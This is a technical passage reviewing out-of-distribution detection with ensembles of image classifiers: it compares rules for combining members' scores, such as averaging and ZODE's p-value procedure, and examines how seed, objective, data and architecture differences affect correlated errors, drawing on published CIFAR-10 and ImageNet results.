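So far, all members have been equally good. Suppose instead that two members have independent errors with unit variance, but the mean score of OOD inputs is 2 standard deviations above that of ID inputs for one member and only 0.5 above for the other. Averaging their scores gives a separation of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1/√2, so the separation is 1.77 standard deviations. The average performs worse than the better member alone, and FPR95 rises from 36% to 45%.

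The best weights for independent members are proportional to their separations, here four to one. The weighted score has a separation of √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06 and an FPR95 of 34%. The weak member can therefore help slightly, but only if the engineer knows how weak it is.

With equal weights, a pair of independent members has a separation of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. This exceeds the better member's separation only if the weaker member's separation is more than √2 − 1 (about 41%) of the better one's, or about 0.83 in the example. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the same formula for the combined sensitivity of two people making a joint decision. In an experiment described in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, one person in each pair received noisier stimuli. The pairs did worse than their better member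 under one form of communication, as the formula predicts, but about as well as that member under another.

Correlation makes a weak member even less useful. If the scores in the example had a correlation of 0.25, the best weight for the weak member would be zero. Above 0.25, the best weight would be negative, because the weak member's score would be useful mainly for estimating noise to subtract from the better member's score. Finding such weights requires OOD examples, which engineers usually lack, so they usually weight the members equally.

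There is therefore a trade-off between quality and independence. Tumer and Ghosh point out that training classifiers on different parts of the data makes their errors less correlated but can also make each classifier worse, which may cancel the gain. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three of the leading judges alone, with an effective number of 1.4, reached 93.3%.

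### Flagging an input when any member does

Averaging can also fail because members' scores are on different scales. If one network's energy scores vary ten times as much as another's, its scores dominate the average even if they are no more informative. An engineer can avoid this by giving each member its own threshold and combining the decisions.

The simplest such rule flags an input if any member flags it. This lets one member catch what another misses, but it also accumulates false alarms, which are ID inputs wrongly flagged. If five independent detectors each accept 95% of ID inputs, all five accept only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77.4% of them, so the ensemble wrongly flags 22.6%.

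In the Gaussian example, the rule has an FPR95 of 9.5%, compared with 0.2% for the averaged score. For a fair comparison, the ensemble as a whole must accept 95% of ID inputs, so each of the five members must accept about 99%. Without this adjustment, only 0.6% of OOD inputs get past all five members, which makes the rule look better than it is.

However, averaging scores is not always the best way to combine them. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent scores, where OOD inputs raise one score by 1 and lower the other by 1. Their average then has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, so it can't be used for detection, even though the score that rises still could be.

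### How ZODE combines p-values

Xue and colleagues wanted to preserve a strong warning from one model without multiplying false alarms. Their method, ZODE (Zoo-based OOD Detection Enhancement), uses a collection, or "zoo", of pre-trained models and converts each model's score to a p-value. This is the probability that an ID input would score at least as high as the one observed. A p-value of 0.02 means that only 2% of ID inputs look at least as unfamiliar to that model. Because p-values share a scale, the models can use very different scores.

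With M models and a target false alarm rate α, usually 0.05, ZODE works as follows:

1. Before deployment, compute every model's score on a set of ID inputs and store the results.
2. For a new input, compute each model's score and its p-value, the share of that model's stored scores that are at least as high.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Compare the smallest with α/M, the next with 2α/M, and so on up to the largest, which is compared with α.
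5. Flag the input if any p-value is at or below its limit. If the last one to meet its limit is in position k, the k models with the smallest p-values count as having detected the input.

Steps 3 to 5 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a statistical method for testing many hypotheses at once. The table shows it applied to two inputs, with five models and α = 0.05.

| Position | Limit | Input A | Input B |
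|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | **0.004** | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | **0.048** |

For input A, one model gives a p-value of 0.004, which is below 0.01, so ZODE flags the input even though the other four p-values are not unusually low. For input B, the four smallest p-values all exceed their limits, but the largest is 0.048, below its limit of 0.05. ZODE flags this input because all five p-values are fairly low, although none is low enough on its own. The simpler Bonferroni rule compares every p-value with α/M = 0.01, so it would flag A but accept B.

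ZODE makes only limited use of such weak evidence. It would accept an input if all five p-values were 0.06, even though fewer than one in a million ID inputs would get five p-values that low if the models were independent. An averaged score would use this combined evidence.

The Gaussian example shows when each rule works best. In the next table, the members are independent and every rule accepts 95% of ID inputs. The middle column gives FPR95 when all five members separate OOD from ID inputs by 2 standard deviations. The last column gives FPR95 when one member separates them by 4 standard deviations and the others don't separate them at all.

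| Rule | All five separate by 2 | One separates by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 44% |
| Any member flags | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| ZODE | 7.3% | 4.4% |

Averaging works much better than the any-member rule when every member has some evidence of a shift, but much worse when only one member does. When the evidence is spread across members, ZODE works slightly better than the any-member rule but still much worse than averaging.

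The experiments by Magesh and colleagues resemble the case in the last column. The researchers used a similar procedure to combine 11 scores from different layers of one network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that different layers were useful for different OOD sets. With false alarms limited to 10%, their procedure detected 97.1% of house-number images, while a majority vote of the same scores detected 81.1%.

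### Comparing the rules on real models

In *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection*, Xue, He and colleagues compared several rules on the same models. The table gives their ImageNet results from the published version, in percent. The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule is a stricter version of ZODE's procedure that allows for any kind of dependence between the members.

| Rule | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | AUROC |
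|---|---|---|---|
| Any member flags | 85.8 | 10.4 | 94.5 |
| Average p-value is low | 98.1 | 44.4 | 93.9 |
| At least 60% of members flag | 95.4 | 29.8 | 94.0 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 98.2 | 42.2 | 94.2 |
| ZODE | 94.7 | 24.1 | 94.6 |

Most of ZODE's apparent advantage over averaging comes from where each rule set its threshold. ZODE accepted 24.1% of OOD inputs and averaging accepted 44.4%, but averaging also accepted more ID inputs, because it flagged an input only if the average p-value was below a fixed limit, which rarely happens. The five rules differ by less than one point in AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

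With a fair threshold, averaging p-values might even beat ZODE on CIFAR-10. Xue and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.98% for the average p-value and 99.12% for ZODE. At the 95% threshold, 5% of ID inputs are flagged, and every accepted OOD input scores lower than all of them. If a share f of OOD inputs is accepted, at least 0.05f of all pairs of one ID and one OOD input are therefore in the wrong order. An AUROC of 99.98% means that about 0.02% of pairs are in the wrong order, so f can be at most about 0.5%, compared with 3.8% for ZODE. This limit is inferred from the AUROC, because Xue and colleagues do not report the averaging rule at this threshold.

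In the ImageNet tests, the strongest of ZODE's six models outperformed the full ensemble on two of the four OOD sets.

### Independence, false alarms and missed inputs

Xue and colleagues prove that ZODE accepts an ID input with probability at least 1 − α if the members' scores for that input are independent. The case of two members shows why. An ID input's p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. ZODE accepts the input if both p-values exceed α/2 and at least one exceeds α. The probability that both exceed α/2 is (1 − α/2)². From this, subtract the probability that both lie between α/2 and α, which is (α/2)²:

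(1 − α/2)² − (α/2)² = 1 − α

The probability is also exactly 1 − α for larger ensembles, so the theorem is correct. However, its proof in the 2022 preprint uses a formula that gives probabilities above 1.

Real members are rarely independent, but positive dependence usually does not cause extra false alarms. If five members always give the same p-value, ZODE flags an ID input only when that value is at most 0.05, which again happens 5% of the time. Between independence and identical p-values, positively correlated Gaussian scores give a false alarm rate of 5% or less. Xue and colleagues cite a proof by Benjamini and Yekutieli that covers certain kinds of positive dependence.

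Magesh and colleagues warn that detectors may not meet the proof's conditions, because all the p-values come from the same input and the same stored ID data. They therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M. For five members the divisor is 2.28, so the smallest limit falls from 0.01 to 0.0044 and the largest from 0.05 to 0.022. The detector would then still flag input A but would accept input B. They also add a safety margin because the set of ID data is finite. If that margin halved the corrected limits, the detector would accept input A too.

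This correction protects against the worst possible dependence, but it makes ZODE miss more OOD inputs. It only makes α smaller, so it does not change how ZODE ranks inputs. An engineer can instead measure the false alarm rate of the whole ensemble on separate ID data and adjust α. On ImageNet, Xue and colleagues set α to 6.5% to accept about 95% of ID inputs, which suggests that ZODE flagged fewer than 5% of them at the original setting.

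The any-member rule's acceptance rate on ID data directly indicates whether members' false alarms are dependent. With seven CIFAR-10 models, the rule accepted 69.9% of ID inputs, almost exactly the 69.8% expected from independent members. With five ImageNet models, it accepted 88.5% instead of the expected 77.4%, so those models often raised false alarms on the same images. The CIFAR-10 result is encouraging, but it concerns only false alarms, and members that raise them independently can still miss the same OOD inputs.

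Positive dependence mainly reduces detection power, the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches. In the Gaussian example, at a false alarm rate of 5%, ZODE's FPR95 is 7.3% with five independent members but 36% with five perfectly correlated members, the same as for one model. Adjusting α cannot recover the information lost to correlation.

The published paper also proves that ZODE detects an OOD input with high probability as the number of models grows. The proof assumes that a fixed proportion of the models can detect the input and that these models give it very small p-values often enough. If every model misses the input, that proportion is zero and the guarantee does not apply. Adding models helps with such an input only if some of the new models respond to features that the existing ones do not use.

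## Which differences in training produce different errors

Changing the seed requires only another training run, while changing the objective or data source takes more work, so an engineer needs to know how much each change reduces the overlap between the shifted inputs that ensemble members miss. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by comparing networks' weights and features or by checking whether two classifiers mislabel the same images. Fewer experiments measure the effect on shift detection.

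### How much a new seed changes

Training moves a network's weights into one of the loss surface's many basins, which are regions of low loss. Networks that start from different random weights end up in different basins. Earlier experiments found that these networks also make different predictions, whereas networks taken from a single training run predict much the same thing even when their weights are far apart. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci et al., 2024) describes this as the common explanation for the success of deep ensembles.

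Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five DenseNet-121 convolutional networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied little, from 74.25% to 74.46%, but FPR95 on iNaturalist, the OOD data, ranged from 52.9% to 60.9% with the energy score. With RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of a network's features before computing the energy, it ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. The energy score's FPR95 was 31 points lower than RankFeat's for one seed and 14 points higher for another.

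Ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 also varied widely in OOD detection. With k-nearest-neighbour distance, FPR95 on images of house numbers ranged from 36.9% to 71.2%. The average over five OOD sets ranged from 39.9% to 50.9%, with a standard deviation of about three points. With only one training run per method, a gain of two or three points on this benchmark could easily be due to chance.

This spread shows that some seeds produce better detectors than others, but not that the detectors miss different images. The gain from combining networks is better evidence that they do. The table gives the DenseNets' FPR95 in percent, averaged over iNaturalist, Textures, Places and SUN, another scene dataset.

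| Score | One network | Four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| Energy | 56.2 | 50.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.4 | 71.8 |
| RankFeat | 55.4 | 37.7 |

The 5.6-point gain with energy is close to the 4.3 points that Xia and Bouganis found with five ResNet-50s. The gain with RankFeat was far larger, partly because some single networks performed poorly with it. On SUN, four networks with RankFeat had an average FPR95 of 38.7%, while the best single network reached 34.7%.

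Fang and colleagues also stress that results vary less between ensembles than between single networks. Some of this difference comes from their experimental design. They drew each ensemble of four from the same five networks, so any two ensembles share at least three members.

Independent training runs seem to be necessary for these gains. Fang and colleagues made extra ensemble members by adding random noise to the weights of one trained network, and the resulting ensemble detected out-of-distribution images less well than an ensemble of separately trained networks.

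### Whether networks with different seeds are rearranged copies

Changing the random seed may change a network less than it appears to, because the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. Two networks in different basins might therefore compute nearly the same function with their units in a different order, and researchers have written algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's.

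Lion and colleagues reordered the units of networks in ensembles of five small ResNets, matching every member to one reference network. Before reordering, a network whose weights were a random mixture of the five members' weights was 72 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the members. After reordering, the gap was still 26 points on CIFAR-10 and 45 on CIFAR-100, so the members differed in more than the order of their units.

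Being able to line up two networks' weights is not evidence that they make the same errors, because reordering a network's units does not change its predictions. The reordered ensemble in the experiment was therefore exactly as accurate as the original. Even if reordering had put all five networks in one basin, they would have kept every difference in their predictions.

Ensembles gain less accuracy when their members share the early part of training. Lion and colleagues trained one network for an initial period, then continued from that point several times, each with the examples in a different order. On CIFAR-100, a single network averaged 73.4% accuracy, this ensemble 75.9%, and an ensemble of fully separate networks 78.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 55.4%, 59.8% and 62.9%. Reordering the examples gave slightly more than half the gain from training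 fully separate networks.

However, when they also trained members within one basin to imitate separately trained networks, much of the gap closed. A basin can apparently contain varied networks, but ordinary training from a shared start does not produce them.

Xu and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument, about features instead of weights. They propose that a simple linear map turns the features of one network into those of another trained with a different seed, for ID and OOD images alike. To test this they define a self-coupling index, which they compute as follows:

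1. Take a small set of training images and record both networks' features, h₁ and h₂.
2. Fit a matrix A and a vector b such that h₁ = A h₂ + b on those images.
3. Apply the same map to the second network's features for n test images.
4. Treat each image's features as a point with mass 1/n, and find the cheapest way to move the mass from one network's points to the other's. Pᵢⱼ is the mass that goes between image i and image j.
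5. Add up the mass that stays with the same image.

When every image is counted, the index is C = Σᵢ Pᵢᵢ. Xu and colleagues keep only the top k entries and rescale. C is 1 if each image in one network matches itself in the other. With the 512 images they use, C would be about 0.002 if the mass were spread evenly over all possible matches.

They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several objectives. Cross-entropy, the usual one, rewards a classifier for giving the correct label a high probability. SimCLR uses no labels and pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image while pushing those of different images apart. SupCon, or supervised contrastive training, pulls together the features of all the images of a class.

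Two cross-entropy networks with different seeds had an index of 0.86. The index was about 0.2 for cross-entropy and SupCon, and about 0.09 for cross-entropy and SimCLR. It was about 0.35 for SimCLR and MoCo, both contrastive methods that use no labels, so some pairs of objectives produce more similar features than others. On ImageNet, the index for two seeds fell to about 0.72, which suggests that changing the seed produces more variety on a harder task.

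After reordering the networks' units, Xu and colleagues also measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between two networks' weights. It was 0.10 for two networks trained with cross-entropy from different seeds, and between 2.1 and 2.4 for networks trained with different objectives. A uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so somewhere along the line between networks with different objectives, the network is roughly as bad as guessing. But the barrier is a measure of weights, so the objection about reordering applies to it too.

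A linear map between features would be more damaging to seed ensembles. If it held exactly and could be inverted, Mahalanobis distance would be identical in both networks, because A and b cancel:

(Ah + b − Aμ − b)ᵀ (ASAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ah + b − Aμ − b) = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

A second network would then add nothing to that score. Any linear head on one network would also have an exact equivalent on the other.

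But an index of 0.86 is far from enough to show this. A high index only requires that an image's mapped features lie closer to that image's features in the other network than to those of the other 511 images. A map can meet this requirement and still change the image's distance from the training data, which the detector uses. This would explain how networks that differ only in their seed can have nearly matching features while their FPR95 varies by 11 points.

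### Classification errors across 82 models

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained or collected 82 image classifiers and compared each one's errors with those of a standard ResNet-50 that is 76.5% accurate on ImageNet. They measured error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. They restricted the main comparison to models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that a better second model could not explain the results.

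The table shows some of these pairs. ALIGN, like CLIP, learned from images with accompanying text. A "zero-shot" model uses only the class names, without training on ImageNet labels. The error correlation is not in the paper but can be calculated from the published accuracies and error inconsistency.

| Second model | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Error inconsistency | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
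|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 0.085 | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 with strong dropout | Hyper-parameters | 0.106 | 0.72 | 76.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 0.114 | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Architecture | 0.147 | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| SimCLR, fine-tuned | Objective | 0.128 | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| CLIP (small) with a trained head | Data and objective | 0.169 | 0.54 | 80.4% |
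| CLIP (large), zero-shot | Data and objective | 0.214 | 0.40 | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Data and objective | 0.230 | 0.37 | 83.4% |

If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and d is the error inconsistency, both models are wrong on a share (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2 of the images. For the ResNet-50 and ALIGN, that is (0.235 + 0.245 − 0.230)/2 = 12.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.235 × 0.245 = 5.8%. Even the most different pair errs together about twice as often as it would if the errors were independent.

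Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that models' errors become less correlated as their training differs more. They rank the differences from smallest to largest effect: seed, hyper-parameters, architecture, objective and data. That order holds only on average. The transformer was trained on the same images as the ResNet-50 with the same kind of objective, yet its errors were more inconsistent than those of SimCLR, which has a different objective. Only two models represent a change of objective. The effects of the different changes are also hard to separate. ALIGN, for example, differs from the ResNet-50 in its images, objective and architecture, and it has no head trained on ImageNet.

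The head alone accounts for some of the effect. Two very different encoders make more correlated errors once both have heads trained on the same labels. Fitting a linear head to ALIGN's features with ImageNet labels raised its accuracy to 84.7%, but also raised the correlation between its errors and the ResNet-50's from 0.37 to 0.48. The same step raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.50 for the large CLIP and from 0.40 to 0.54 for the small one. Perhaps the new head learns quirks of the ImageNet labels that the ResNet-50 has also learned.

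Less correlated errors help a pair only if its combined prediction follows the correct member when the two disagree, and this also happened more often with dissimilar models. The published figures imply that, when only one member was correct, the pair was right on roughly 61% of images if the second model differed only in its seed, and 82% if it was ALIGN. Dissimilar models did better because they specialised. The small CLIP tended to be more confident than the ResNet-50 on the images that only CLIP classified correctly, and vice versa. CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds did not specialise in this way.

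A further experiment suggests that the different errors come from differences in the models' features. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues joined the feature vectors of two models end to end, ranked the features by how little they overlapped, and trained a linear classifier on the top-ranked ones. Pairs that differed in seed needed 2,304 features on average to reach 76% accuracy, while pairs that differed in architecture needed 1,392 and pairs that differed in training data needed 512.

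The researchers also computed centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same images, but this general measure of feature similarity did not correlate well with how often the models erred together. That is another reason to be careful with the self-coupling index.

These results concern classification accuracy, not detection, because every test image belonged to a known class. ALIGN may correctly classify a tool that the ResNet-50 misclassifies, yet both may be equally confident about a tool that belongs to none of the classes.

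In figures from Fang and colleagues, adding a model with a different architecture improved detection about as much as adding one with a different seed. One of their DenseNets had an average FPR95 of 54.2% with energy on the four ImageNet test sets. Pairing it with a second DenseNet, which scored 57.4% alone, lowered the average to 52.2%. Pairing it instead with a ResNet-50, which scored 57.6% alone, lowered it to 52.1%. This is a rough check based on a single comparison between two convolutional designs, and a transformer might have helped more.

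### Combining three training objectives

Xu and colleagues tested how different training objectives affect detection. Their Multi-Comprehension Ensemble has three networks with the same architecture and training images, one trained with cross-entropy, one with SimCLR and one with SupCon. It averages the three feature vectors and computes a detection score from the average. The table gives FPR95 in percent with k-nearest-neighbour distance. The first column shows the average over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10, the second uses CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, and the third shows the average over four OOD sets for ImageNet.

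| Members | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, near OOD | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cross-entropy | 30.8 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
| One SimCLR | 37.3 | 62.4 | 51.5 |
| One SupCon | 11.1 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Three cross-entropy seeds | 27.8 | 53.4 | 46.4 |
| Three SimCLR seeds | 39.0 | 68.5 | 51.1 |
| Three SupCon seeds | 9.3 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Three objectives | 5.6 | 23.4 | 30.7 |

Two entries in the first column correct averages in the paper. The paper gives 29.3% for one SimCLR network and 10.3% for three SupCon networks, but their results on the five sets average 37.3% and 9.3%. Extra SimCLR seeds changed the average little, although the published 29.3% makes them appear to do great harm.

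On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three models trained with cross-entropy from different seeds lowered FPR95 by three points, while an ensemble of three models trained with different objectives lowered it by 25 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of features in the second ensemble, which had a self-coupling index of 0.13, compared with 0.87 for the first.

Most of that difference comes from SupCon training. A single SupCon network has an FPR95 of 11.1%, so switching one network from cross-entropy to SupCon accounts for nearly 20 of the 25 points without an ensemble. A fair comparison therefore starts from the single SupCon network. Adding two more SupCon networks with different seeds lowers FPR95 by 1.8 points, while adding the cross-entropy and SimCLR networks lowers it by 5.5.

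Pairs of networks show the same thing:

| Pair | Self-coupling index | FPR95 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and SimCLR | 0.09 | 25.0 |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 0.21 | 9.4 |
| SimCLR and SupCon | 0.10 | 9.4 |
| Two SupCon seeds | 0.88 | 12.3 |

The cross-entropy and SimCLR networks have very dissimilar features, and together they do better than either alone. But the pair still misses more than twice as many OOD images as one SupCon network, so dissimilar features don't make up for the lack of a strong member. The similarity index also doesn't predict how the other pairs rank. SupCon does equally well with either partner, although its features are about twice as similar to the cross-entropy network's as to the SimCLR network's.

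The mixed pairs beat a single SupCon network by less than two points, which is too small a margin to rely on. Two SupCon networks trained from different seeds did slightly worse together than one alone, which gives an idea of the noise. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they took some of the single-network results from an earlier paper, so the training may not have been identical.

The near-OOD result is more convincing. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, adding two more SupCon seeds to a single network improved the result by less than a point, while adding networks trained with the two other objectives improved it by 14. Both of those networks were much weaker than SupCon on this test. As the Gaussian example showed, a weak member with equal weight tends to make an average worse unless it adds new information, so these networks probably respond to properties that SupCon's features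 lack. On ImageNet, the mixed ensemble beat three SupCon seeds by five points on average, though it lost on SUN, by 43.0% to 38.7%. This evidence is still indirect, since the paper does not report how many OOD images all three members miss.

The benefit also depends on the detection score. With the energy score on CIFAR-10, a single cross-entropy network had an FPR95 of 38.0%. An ensemble of three networks trained from different seeds had 36.6%, and an ensemble of three trained with different objectives had 23.2%. With Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, the mixed-objective ensemble was worse than a single network, with an FPR95 of 98.9% compared with 87.4%.

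Xu and colleagues also built a version from three transformers, one pre-trained with cross-entropy, one with contrastive learning and one by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Its FPR95 on ImageNet was 30.6%, against 38.2% for the cross-entropy transformer alone. Without results for each of the other two transformers, we can't rule out that the improvement again came from one good member.

To choose members, they propose minimising

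(1/M) Σᵢ L(Hᵢ) + λ × (average self-coupling index over all pairs)

where L(Hᵢ) is member i's classification loss on ID data and λ sets how much variety counts. The rule rightly balances quality against variety, but classification loss is a poor stand-in for detection quality. The five DenseNets were almost equally accurate and differed greatly as detectors.

### Training on different subsets of the data

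Training each member on its own sample of the images is an old way to make classifiers differ. Xu and colleagues trained three cross-entropy networks on separately drawn 80% samples of CIFAR-10. FPR95 rose to 50.9%, 20 points higher than with one network trained on the full dataset. The index fell only to 0.83, so the separate samples added almost no variety.

They attribute the result to the members learning the ID data less well. That may be right, but 80% of CIFAR-10 is still 40,000 images, and a loss of 20 points is surprisingly large. Testing a single network trained on 80% of the data would show whether the members were weak or combining them failed, but the paper does not include this test. The direction of the result does match earlier work, cited by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, in which ensembles trained on random subsets were no more accurate than one network trained on the full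 set.

Random subsets of one dataset differ less from each other than datasets with different origins do. Each 80% sample contains the same kinds of images in the same proportions, and any two samples share most of their images. CLIP and ALIGN were trained on images that other people had collected in a different way, paired with text instead of class labels.

### Comparing ensembles with larger networks

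An ensemble of three has three times as many parameters as one member, so Xu and colleagues also tested a single 62-layer ResNet with as many parameters as the whole ensemble, about 27 million. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet had an FPR95 of 23.8% (lower is better), compared with 27.8% for an ensemble of three cross-entropy models trained from different seeds and 5.6% for an ensemble of three models trained with different objectives.

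The comparison does show that a larger network can provide all the benefit of combining three seeds. It is less informative about combining three objectives, because a single SupCon network a third of the size easily beats the large ResNet. The right control would be a large network trained with SupCon. Xu and colleagues also trained a single small network to imitate the mixed ensemble, and it reached 8.2%. One network can evidently hold most of what the three members learned when it is trained to imitate them.

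Among networks trained in the ordinary way, Fang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either an ensemble or a single network. With the energy score on ImageNet, three DenseNets averaged 51.3% and one ResNet-50 of similar total size averaged 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18s averaged 41.2% and one wide ResNet averaged 30.9%. Both comparisons change the architecture as well as the number of networks, so neither isolates the effect of using an ensemble.

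### Averaging features from unaligned networks

The Multi-Comprehension Ensemble averages feature vectors position by position, although the order of units in each network is arbitrary. The hundredth feature of one network has no particular connection to the hundredth feature of another. In principle, averaging can destroy information that every member has. Suppose two networks each have two features:

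| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Network 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The second network is a copy of the first with its units swapped. Both networks separate the two images perfectly, but their average does not separate the images at all.

Xu and colleagues reply that two vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so they do not cancel. Let u be the difference between a test image's features and a training image's features in one network, and v the same difference in the other. After averaging, the squared distance between the two images is

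¼ (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2 u·v)

The first two terms do not depend on the order of the units, but u·v does. In the example, u·v is −2, so the last term cancels the first two. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and for two random directions in 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between u and v is typically about 0.04 in magnitude. The last term is then small compared with the first two, and averaging is roughly equivalent to adding the members' squared distances.

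This defence is reasonable for differences between features. It is weaker for the feature vectors, because these networks set negative values to zero, and two vectors without negative entries are not close to perpendicular. For example, if the entries are independent standard normal values with the negatives set to zero, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.32. Trained networks also do not have random features, so an experiment is necessary to answer the question.

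Fang and colleagues averaged the features of three CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s that differed only in seed, then computed k-nearest-neighbour distance from the averaged features. On iSUN, a set of scenes, FPR95 improved from an average of 38.4% for single networks to 29.9%. On LSUN, another set of scenes, it worsened from 40.1% to 51.5%, which is higher than any of the ten networks had alone. Over all five OOD sets, the gain was about one point.

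Averaging the logits of such networks worked much better. With the energy score, it lowered the average over the same five sets from 48.3% to 41.2%. The order of logits is not arbitrary, because position j stands for class j in every network. The two experiments also use different detection scores, so the order of the units may not be the only reason their results differ.

Averaging logits before computing the energy also makes the score partly reflect disagreement between members. If two members have logits (10, 0) and (0, 10), each has an energy of about −10, but their averaged logits are (5, 5), with an energy of about −5.7. The higher energy marks the input as more unfamiliar. If both members had logits (10, 0), the energy of the average would stay at about −10. Fang and colleagues found that this method had a lower FPR95 than ZODE with the same four DenseNets (50.6% against 56.8%), but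 its overall ranking of images was hardly better, with an AUROC of 89.0% against 88.7%.

Fang and colleagues report large gains from RankFeat and Mahalanobis distance and suggest that features carry more varied information than logits. The RankFeat result does not support this explanation, because their ensemble modifies each network's features separately and then averages the logits, without ever combining features from different networks.

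They also warn that averaging features may not help when the architectures differ. It is impossible when the networks have different numbers of features, as with a ResNet-18, which has 512, and their wide ResNet, which has 640. Joining the feature vectors end to end, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did for classification, avoids both problems. The squared distance is then exactly ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², whatever the order or number of units. An engineer can also compute a score for each network and average the scores. Xu and colleagues tried neither alternative, so their three objectives may offer more or less benefit than their results with averaged features suggest.

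## Detection with models pre-trained on different data and objectives

The simplest way to get varied members is to collect networks that other people have already trained. These often differ in data, objective and architecture at once, so a test can show that an ensemble works without showing which difference mattered. The test should at least compare the ensemble with its best member, since an engineer could use that member alone. This comparison slightly favors the best member, because identifying it requires OOD data that engineers usually lack.

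### ZODE on CIFAR-10

Xue and colleagues tested ZODE, their method for combining p-values, on seven networks trained on CIFAR-10. Five ResNets of different depths and a DenseNet were trained with cross-entropy, and a second ResNet-18 was trained with a contrastive objective. Each network scored an image by its distance to the 50th-nearest training image. The table shows FPR95 in percent for the three best networks and the ensemble.

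| Detector | House numbers | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
| DenseNet | 10.2 | 7.9 | 10.9 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 20.9 | 41.4 | 20.8 |
| ZODE, seven members | 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 3.8 |

Picking the best member separately for each test set would give an average FPR95 of 9.2%, more than twice ZODE's 3.8%, so the members must catch different images within the same set. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the contrastive network had an FPR95 of 38.8% and the other six members ranged from 46.7% to 52.2%, but the ensemble reached 18.3%. The number of neighbours matters little. With only the nearest neighbour, the best member averaged 12.5% and ZODE 4.9%.

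The evidence for other detection scores is weaker. With Mahalanobis distance, ZODE averaged 21.6%, compared with 37.9% for a single network, but it did worse on house numbers, at 18.2% compared with 9.2%. Xue and colleagues took the single-network figures from an earlier paper, so we can't tell from them whether ZODE beat its own best member.

*DSDE* (2024), a later method that builds on ZODE, attributes its results to several models capturing a wider variety of features. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with seven photographs from Places, each caught by a different one of the seven networks. A photograph counts as caught by one network if that network's p-value is below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and none of the others meets its own limit. The second-lowest p-value could be 0.02, which misses its limit of 0.014 but would be low enough to flag the image at the usual 5% threshold if that network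 were used alone. The photographs show that members can differ sharply on an image, but not how often they do.

### ZODE on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Xue and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon, a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on about a billion images, and three Swin V2 transformers that differ in size and resolution. Three of the five models are therefore closely related. The table again gives FPR95 in percent.

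| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 15.6 | 38.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 15.2 | 56.1 | 61.7 | 26.1 | 39.8 |
| Swin-B256 | 9.1 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Swin-B384 | 5.7 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 38.4 | 36.5 |
| Swin-L256 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| ZODE, five members | 5.0 | 48.9 | 54.0 | 4.6 | 28.1 |

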